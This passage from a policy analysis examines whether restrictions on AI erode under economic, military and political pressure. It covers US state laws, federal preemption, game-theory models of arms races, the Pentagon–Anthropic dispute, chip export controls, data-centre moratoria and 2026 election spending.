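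Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy delivered by AI and allowed therapists to use AI only for supporting tasks such as keeping records. Social workers backed the law, which protects their profession as well as their patients. Like the rule reserving medical scans for radiologists, it is the kind of restriction that theory suggests is most likely to last. It also restricts less than it seems to, because people can still discuss their troubles with a general chatbot.

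Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and the businesses that used their systems to guard against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May, before it took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected to the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements".

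This is the clearest case of erosion among the laws, because businesses had complained about the cost and nobody had shown that automated decisions had become fairer in the meantime. But there are other possible explanations. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued to stop the law, and the state changed it before a court ruled. Polis had also expressed doubts when he signed the original law.

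Legislators relaxed both Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties, which applied to banks, employers and hospitals as well as to AI companies. The rules that survived in California and the EU applied mainly to a few developers. Theories of lobbying would lead one to expect the reverse, because a few large firms should organise more easily than many small ones. But banks and hospitals already had trade associations, so a law that affected many industries faced several organised opponents at once. This supports the premise that widely spread payoffs add to the pressure to relax rules, at least when the beneficiaries belong to organisations that already lobby.

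### Attempts to override the states

Companies that cannot defeat state laws one at a time have asked the federal government to preempt, or override, them all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

The vote margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. A compromise had collapsed the night before, and even Ted Cruz, the senator who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. Still, the result protected state AI laws. A federal override must pass both chambers, so it faces the same veto points that make other AI legislation hard to enact in Congress.

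President Trump then turned to measures that did not need a vote. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this. State laws stay in force unless a court or Congress sets them aside. The order may still have had an effect, because a state that expects a lawsuit has a reason to soften its law first, as Colorado did.

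CCIA's economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, or roughly $60 billion a year. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from tax revenue generated by faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if it were accurate, few taxpayers would notice money the government never collected, so the estimate is a poor basis for a popular campaign.

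Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted in June 2026. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Republican legislator from Utah who objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

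Gains in training efficiency support his argument. Even at the slowest estimated rate, the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year. Three years from now, a developer could therefore match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with 1/27 of the computation, well below the federal threshold. If the ban on new state duties also covered smaller developers, no state could fill that gap in federal coverage.

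By early December the bill had moved towards stricter rules. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require more incident reports, and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed. *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* (PYMNTS) reports that governors of both parties have asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children.

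The industry's growing wealth has funded persistent pressure to override state AI laws, as the erosion argument predicts, but after a year and a half of these efforts Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so.

### Why light rules survive

The surviving laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure, which costs developers little. Suppose complying with a reporting law costs a developer $20 million a year, while another rule delays a new model by three months. If the model would have earned $1 billion a month, the delay would cost $3 billion. A $10 million lobbying campaign that raised the chance of repeal by one percentage point would be worth $200,000 a year against the reporting law and $30 million against the delay, so the developer would have reason to fight only the delay.

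The leading developers had also already taken on much of the cost of complying. Anthropic credits its policy and similar ones with helping to shape the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. A law that makes every large developer publish a safety policy costs little for those that already have one, and it stops competitors from saving money by publishing nothing. This removes part of the collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

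The survival of these laws therefore does not refute the erosion argument, which predicts that the most costly restrictions will erode first. Anthropic's pledge and Colorado's law fit that prediction best, and the EU's delay partly fits it.

Very few strict rules exist, however. California's governor vetoed one, New York's legislature gave up another before it became law, and Colorado replaced a third before anyone had to obey it. Economic pressure seems to have acted mostly before the restrictions began, so we can learn little from these cases about how long a strict rule would last once a government was enforcing it. A government that overcame that much resistance at the start might also be better able to defend the rule later.

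Disclosure laws could lead to stricter ones, because incident reports give legislators evidence they would otherwise lack. But disclosure laws could also satisfy the public and make stricter laws seem unnecessary. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to block the release of catastrophically risky models. If Congress added that power to a reporting law, the law could cost developers billions instead of millions, and they would have a much stronger reason to fight it.

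## Military demand and rivalry between states

A legislature that overcame its AI developers' opposition to restrictions would still have to persuade its military leaders. The commercial benefits of AI are worth much the same whatever other countries do. If a model helps Danish hospitals find tumours earlier, Danish patients gain just as much when Swedish hospitals use it too. Most military benefits, however, depend on what rivals can do. An army that can choose targets twice as fast has an advantage only until the other army can do the same. When one state holds back, its rival therefore has more to gain by continuing.

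### When states mainly fear falling behind

In this example, states A and B each choose whether to restrain or continue their AI programmes. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B continues, A gains 1 by continuing, getting 1 instead of 0. If B restrains, A gains 2 by continuing, getting 5 instead of 3, so B's restraint doubles A's gain from continuing. Continuing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both continue and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

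Inspections can help if B resumes work as soon as it catches A cheating. Inspections alone would not help, since a state certain of its rival's restraint would have the most to gain by breaking the agreement. Over three years, restraint earns A 9. If A cheats and B notices after one year, A gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If B takes two years to notice, A gets 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. Quick detection can therefore sustain restraint even between states that fear only each other, unless a one-year lead is enough to win permanently.

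Threats of sabotage might also give states a reason to hold back. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which each power could attack the other's AI infrastructure, so neither would expect to finish a bid for dominance. If the threat cut A's payoff for continuing alone from 5 to 2, A would prefer to match B's restraint. But B would still have to notice A's programme in time, and an attack could start a war.

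### When both fear the technology more

Now suppose that any advanced AI programme carries an expected harm of 4 to each state, because a system that escaped control would hurt both, whichever had built it. One programme is as dangerous as two, so each state's payoff falls by 4 in every cell except mutual restraint.

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
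| **A continues** | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B restrains, A does best to restrain as well. If B continues, A still does better to continue, because the danger exists anyway and A at least avoids falling behind. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state believes about the other. If A thinks the chance that B is restraining is *p*, it prefers restraint when

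3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > *p* − 3(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must exceed one-third. Inspections now reassure A, and they could be fairly poor and still be good enough. In the first table, no value of *p* would have led A to restrain in a single round.

The harm must exceed 2, the extra payoff A could get by breaking the agreement. If a catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by 100, a 4% chance of one is enough. But if a decisive lead were worth 23 instead of 5, the chance would have to exceed 20%. So the more valuable AI is to an army, the more its government must fear a catastrophe before restraint becomes stable. Both governments must fear it, because if B still saw the situation as in the first table, it would continue whatever A did, and A would then continue too.

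Safer technology can even make things worse. If research cut the expected harm from 4 to 1, both states would go back to racing and get 0 each, instead of the 3 that mutual restraint would have given them. Hatz reports a related result from a model by Stafford and colleagues, in which investing in safety can raise the risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

The result also depends on the assumption that one programme is as dangerous as two. If a second programme added more than 1 to the harm, A would do best to show restraint even if B raced.

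### Why some weapons are easier to ban

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth studied past attempts at arms control and found that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they think it is. They also found that agreements last longer when the limit is clear, states can check one another's compliance and few countries need to take part.

Chemical and biological weapons fit this account. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) describes them as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than ordinary weapons, which made them easier to give up. Landmines show that a ban can weaken when a weapon's military value rises. More than 160 states joined a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, though the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they were leaving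 the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Mines had not become less dangerous to civilians, so this was erosion, although the five governments may have been right that they needed them.

The evidence that low military value makes a ban easier is suggestive at best. There are few cases, and the possible causes are hard to separate because they occur together. Chemical weapons were not very useful, but people also found them abhorrent, and armies had other ways to kill. Historians also judge a weapon's usefulness already knowing whether its ban held, which may bias their judgement. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after it signed the 1972 ban, so some of its leaders evidently thought such weapons were worth having.

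States have also limited some very useful weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile defences in 1972 and later cut their nuclear arsenals. Hatz reports an explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues of why early nuclear diplomacy failed and a later treaty succeeded. In 1946 the Americans proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and refused. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this account, a state that is well behind in AI would have little reason to accept a freeze.

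In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat may also reveal what the inspected state needs to hide from an attacker. For this reason, a government that had kept its word on AI might still refuse to let a rival inspect its military data centres. Peter Barnett sees some hope in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He suggests that checking satellite images, power supplies and chip purchase records could replace some visits. He also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, which would make every later promise harder to check.

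### Is AI harder to restrain than nuclear weapons?

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates it the hardest to control on all of them. The table gives five of his ratings, with a reason to doubt four of them.

| Dimension | Older weapons | AI | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Factories and materials leave traces | Impossible to observe | Frontier training needs very large data centres |
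| Entry barriers | Moderate, or very high for nuclear weapons | Low | Four American firms planned to spend over $700 billion in 2026 |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None | Existing models may do much of what new ones would |
| Time to agree | Decades | Years | How few years depends on forecasts |
| Source of demand | Military only | Military and economic | Little |

Dasdan's best point is that an army could give up nerve gas without hurting the chemical industry, but the same AI model may write software for a bank and plan an air strike. If either the military or businesses stopped wanting better models, the other would still want them. Dasdan concludes that a state could not stop military AI without giving up civilian AI. This holds for training models, but a government could still forbid particular military uses of a model it already has.

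His comparison is weak evidence. It comes from a preliminary working paper that he wrote alone with the help of AI tools, and the ratings are his own. He also rates verification as impossible, but elsewhere discusses partially enforcing an agreement by tracking chips and data centres.

Dasdan claims that continuing is always a state's best choice, as in the first table, but his explanation of why a race is bad even for its winner weakens that claim. He argues that the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system and lose more than it gained. If governments believed that, their situation would be the one in the second table, where a state prefers restraint as long as its rival restrains too. Dasdan concedes that governments may ignore or discount the danger. In that case, their beliefs are the obstacle to restraint, and evidence could change those beliefs.

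He also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years. But the two countries were already fighting, and no agreement limited their drones, so the war is not evidence of how quickly an agreement would erode. More usefully, he names evidence that would refute him, such as a verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months that included the major developers. OpenAI's 11-day pause fell far short of that standard.

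### Developers that dropped their limits on military work

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies. It said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission. It kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. By the end of the year it had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

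Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against a project to analyse drone footage for the US military. In February 2025 it dropped that promise, along with another not to build AI for surveillance that broke international norms. Two of its executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

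Nobody had shown that military AI had become less dangerous, so both changes look like erosion. But the money at stake was small. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue and a far smaller share of Google's. Google cited rivalry between states, a reason it could have given even if the department had paid nothing. Good relations with a government that also writes AI rules and chip controls may have been worth more to both companies than the contracts.

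### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The company's Claude models were already running on classified American systems. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States.

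In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it did so under two separate laws, which led to opposite rulings:

- In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, notes that the judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.
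- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon can stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges relied partly on the company's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. Another developer that enforced its limits in the same way could face the same penalty.

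Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the court had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any contractor. On 18 November the government urged the full court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said again on television that the company was a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. The designation was still in force in late November.

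Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the erosion argument. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the company estimates the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it did not give in. Civilian demand may have made that possible. A company growing so quickly could afford to lose one customer, even a powerful one, whereas a smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have had to agree.

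The limits have affected the Pentagon less than they have affected Anthropic. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had failed. The Pentagon can also buy models from developers with looser terms. One company's restriction on military use may last for years without preventing that use, unless the other suppliers adopt it or a legislature makes it law.

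### Chip sales to China

The commercial value of chip exports created pressure against a security restriction. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's military progress. These controls protect the US lead rather than the public, but an international pause would probably need similar controls.

Nvidia wanted to sell to China, so it designed weaker chips that complied with US export limits and lobbied against the limits. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip but no longer Nvidia's best, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The deal gave the US government a share of the income that the restriction had cost Nvidia.

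Chip exports to China were still small in July 2026, even though Washington had loosened its restriction. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tries to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, Chinese buyers kept sales low, and exports could rise quickly if China's plans changed, without any further change in the American rules.

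The government tightened other parts of the controls in November. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule that requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese firms had been renting computing power in data centres abroad. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule came soon after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over allegations of Chinese spying, which China denies. A scandal can thus lead a government to tighten a restriction while commercial pressure against it is at its highest. Trump had put off tougher limits before his trip to China, telling reporters he did not want to insult his hosts.

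Whether the H200 decision eroded the controls depends on their purpose. Nvidia argues that a ban drives Chinese customers to Chinese chip makers and helps those rivals grow, much as Gladstone thought the British ban had helped Belgium's machine makers. If that is true, limited sales could serve American security. But Nvidia profits from the sales, so it would have made the argument whether or not it was true.

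Trump has also suggested selling China the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. A limit that moves this way can preserve an American lead indefinitely, and in that sense it does not erode. But it would be useless as a precaution against dangerous AI, because China could still eventually reach any given level of capability.

### What followed the agreement to talk

The United States and China have also moved cautiously towards cooperation. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI. Officials held the first round in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two presidents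 agreed to hold another round in November and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Useful exchanges may require more trust than the countries have. Hatz cites Ding's finding from nuclear history that sharing complex safety technology risks exposing sensitive information. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

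Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. At the same summit, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology.

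Arms control research would lead one to expect the kind of restraint promised on military decisions. Neither army wants a machine to start a war without permission, so both give up little by making the promise. The word "major" can also be interpreted broadly, and no inspector could easily tell whether an officer had considered a strike before approving it or had only pressed a button. Neither government has agreed to limit the training of AI models, where it would have to give up more.

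Small agreements have sometimes led quickly to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Each country could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests partly because the two countries could not agree on inspections, and they did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until a treaty of 1987. An AI agreement could not wait 24 years for inspectors, because a compute threshold could become 100 times too high in about four years. It would have to begin with what each country can already see from outside, such as the other's largest data centres and the power they use.

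## Public opposition, stigma and organised resistance to AI

Large data centres, which a rival government can watch from outside, are also the part of AI that most people can see, and many people want fewer of them. On 3 November 2026, American voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Opposition this widespread might keep a restriction in place even if the restriction became very costly.

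If Congress capped frontier AI training, most people would never know what they had missed, but they could easily imagine what a dangerous model might do. A politician who voted to lift the cap would risk blame for any later accident and get little credit if none happened. Workers who feared replacement would have a reason to defend the cap year after year. Under the Senate's present rules, repeal would usually need 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators could block it. Even a tenfold increase in AI's value might not change any of this unless the people missing out noticed and organised.

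### How a scare can outlast the evidence

A technology is stigmatised when the public associates it with danger or wrongdoing and new evidence changes that view only slowly. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain how such a belief can spread. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples. A vivid accident gives them an example, and repeated coverage keeps it fresh in their minds. As more people worry, reporters have a reason to return to the story. People who know little about the danger take other people's alarm as evidence, while those who doubt it keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein accept that this process sometimes draws attention to a real danger that officials had neglected.

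One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built around an old chemical dump. They argue that the evidence of harm to residents was weak, but after months of alarming news the government moved hundreds of families out. The scare also helped to create the Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980 to clean up toxic sites across the country. The law is still in force, but the special taxes on oil and chemical companies that paid for much of the work lapsed at the end of 1995, and Congress did not restore them until the 2020s.

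The psychologist Paul Slovic reports in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people most dread risks that they cannot control, that could kill many at once and that fall on those who do not benefit. They also worry more about dangers that are new or invisible. The more they dread a risk, the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. When researchers asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth.

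Advanced AI has most of these features, and some of the people who build it warn that it could cause human extinction. But people use chatbots themselves every day, which was never true of nuclear reactors. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that in an April 2026 survey by Chapman University, 46% of weekly AI users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. The gap is small, and it may exist because frightened people avoid AI rather than because using it calms them.

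Officials have their own reason to keep a restriction. If a regulator approves a product that kills people, there are victims and hearings, but nobody can name the people who would have been saved by a product the regulator delayed. Suppose lifting a cap has a 95% chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 and a 5% chance of causing harm worth 500. The public can expect to gain 95 − 25 = 70. But an official who would get 1 unit of credit for a success and 50 units of blame for a disaster can expect 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, and will keep the cap.

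People who know what a restriction denies them can press regulators to loosen it. In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and over the next few years the agency sped up its approvals. A cap on AI training would create fewer such campaigners because it would be harder for people to see what they were missing.

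### Support for regulation and support for stopping

The Pew Research Center, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superhuman AI, each surveyed Americans about AI in 2025. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank. The table compares their results with Chapman's and with an NBC exit poll described in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

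| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it quickly with fewer rules | 80% for keeping rules, 9% for speed |
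| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Chapman, April 2026 | 1,221 adults | Fear of what AI will do to politics and to the economy | 51.9% afraid or very afraid for politics, 49.7% for the economy |
| NBC, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two-thirds said more harm |

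The 80% in Gallup's survey wanted rules, but not necessarily a halt. "More slowly" is also a mild description of what people would give up, and fewer might have agreed if the question had mentioned a delayed cancer drug or a smaller pension. The Future of Life Institute's result comes closer to support for stopping, but it combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow superhuman AI. Those who want proof might accept lifting the restriction once a good test existed, so their support would help prevent erosion without necessarily causing lock-in.

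People can hold an opinion without caring much about it. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Yet Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%. Both results can be right, because a voter may call several issues major but can name only one as decisive. In October, half of registered voters told Gallup that the economy was extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of healthcare, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*.

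Voters may dislike something without voting against it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, although President Trump wanted more centres built. A politician who weakened an AI restriction would probably lose few votes over that alone, though a few can be enough to decide a close race.

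### Limits on data centres

Opponents of data centres have used several veto points, including governors' control over permits and, in some towns, local ballots.

| Place | Veto point | What the limit covers | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor's order to withhold environmental permits | New centres of 50 megawatts or more, for a year from July 2026 | In force, but ends early if the state finishes its new standards |
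| Texas | Governor's orders on grid connections and permits | Projects waiting for a state audit | Permit reviews resumed on 16 November |
| Maine | State legislature | New centres of 20 megawatts or more, until November 2027 | Governor vetoed it in the spring |
| One Kansas community | Local ballot | Centres using over 100,000 gallons of water a day, for 10 years | Passed, and only another public vote can reverse it |
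| Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio | Local ballot | All new data centres | Passed with 76% and 77% of the vote |

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gives the details of the Kansas measure, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives the Ohio results. Many of November's measures were narrower than the bans described in headlines. Some applied only to data centers above 25 megawatts or lasted only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval.

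Texas had the largest pause, but it quickly weakened. Cobler's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026) reported that in August Governor Greg Abbott, who had welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to join the state's grid. Residents had complained about power bills, water and noise, and Abbott faced an election in November. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large centres might face delays and that many other projects were exempt. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* later put the count at over 1,800 projects.

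On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that the agency issued at least 16 permits after that date. Texas Public Radio's *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026) reports that officials first denied this, then suspended permits and shut down the agency's automated filing system.

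The agency resumed normal reviews after eight weeks, once it heard that the grid operator had finished gathering information, although the operator's reports were not due until 10 December. According to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, the first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. If Texas had paused to learn what the centres would do to its grid before deciding which to allow, restarting before anyone outside the audit could see the findings looks more like erosion of the restriction than learning from it.

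Abbott had lost the election by then, so he no longer needed the voters who disliked data centres. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium until legislators write stricter rules. Developers are rushing to get permits before she takes office in January. Public opposition may therefore bring the restriction back, but only after many of the projects it would have covered have won approval.

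New York's pause has a clearer end point. It lasts until the state finalises its environmental standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). But because it rests on an executive order, a governor could also end it without the legislature's approval.

The local ballot measures may last longer, as most of the narrowly passed policies in Freitas-Groff's study of state referendums did. Owners of existing data centres also have a reason to defend the new limits. The National Law Review notes that they face less competition when nobody can build new centres nearby, and may be able to charge higher rents. They could come to value the restriction much as Coate and Morris's firms value a policy they have adapted to.

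### Dockworkers, screenwriters and drivers

Some unions have limited automation more firmly than the towns have limited data centres. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days over pay and automation. Their power to block automation came from their ability to close the ports. The contract they ratified in 2025 runs until 2030 and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, though employers may add partly automated cranes if they also add workers. The ban has held so far, partly because employers cannot move a port. On the West Coast, the dockworkers' union accepted automation in a 2008 contract in exchange for pay and other guarantees, and several terminals there now use driverless equipment.

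Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and its actors for 118. The writers' contract stopped studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, and the actors won the right to refuse digital copies of themselves. Both contracts expired in mid-2026, so the unions had to bargain for these limits again within three years. The contracts bound only the studios that signed them, so someone making videos at home could use any AI tool.

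Driverless vehicles show more clearly how much the success of opposition depends on who has the power to block a decision. San Francisco's officials objected to driverless taxis that blocked fire engines, but the state regulated the taxis and let two companies expand in August 2023. In 2023 and 2024 the Teamsters union persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a human in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. In New York the unions only had to stop a change, because state law already requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City, but taxi drivers and transport unions opposed the plan, and she withdrew it a month later because the legislature would not support it.

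The San Francisco taxis are also a small test of stigma. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, one of the two companies, dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about what happened, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its taxis in 2024. Waymo, the other company, kept expanding into new cities. People blamed Cruise more than the technology, perhaps because they could watch Waymo's cars driving safely every day. After a disaster with a frontier model, other developers would presumably argue that their own models were different.

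### Money and votes in 2026

Two networks of political committees spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First, with funding from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, wants stricter ones.

| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates it backed | Winners |
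|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races still open when NDTV Profit counted |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in a New York primary in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million to support him. The result drew more safety advocates into the campaign. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million.

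The industry then largely withdrew from public view. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis of official records quoted in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the networks' biggest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million on her race, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

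Spending did not win technology companies the local ballots either. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports campaigners' claim that the companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. Even if the campaigners greatly overstated the advantage, it gained the companies very little.

Whether AI decided the races for Congress is less clear. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, called the election a referendum on Trump and the economy. Brendan Steinhauser, who wants stricter AI rules, doubted that an earlier moratorium would have saved Abbott, because Abbott lost so heavily.

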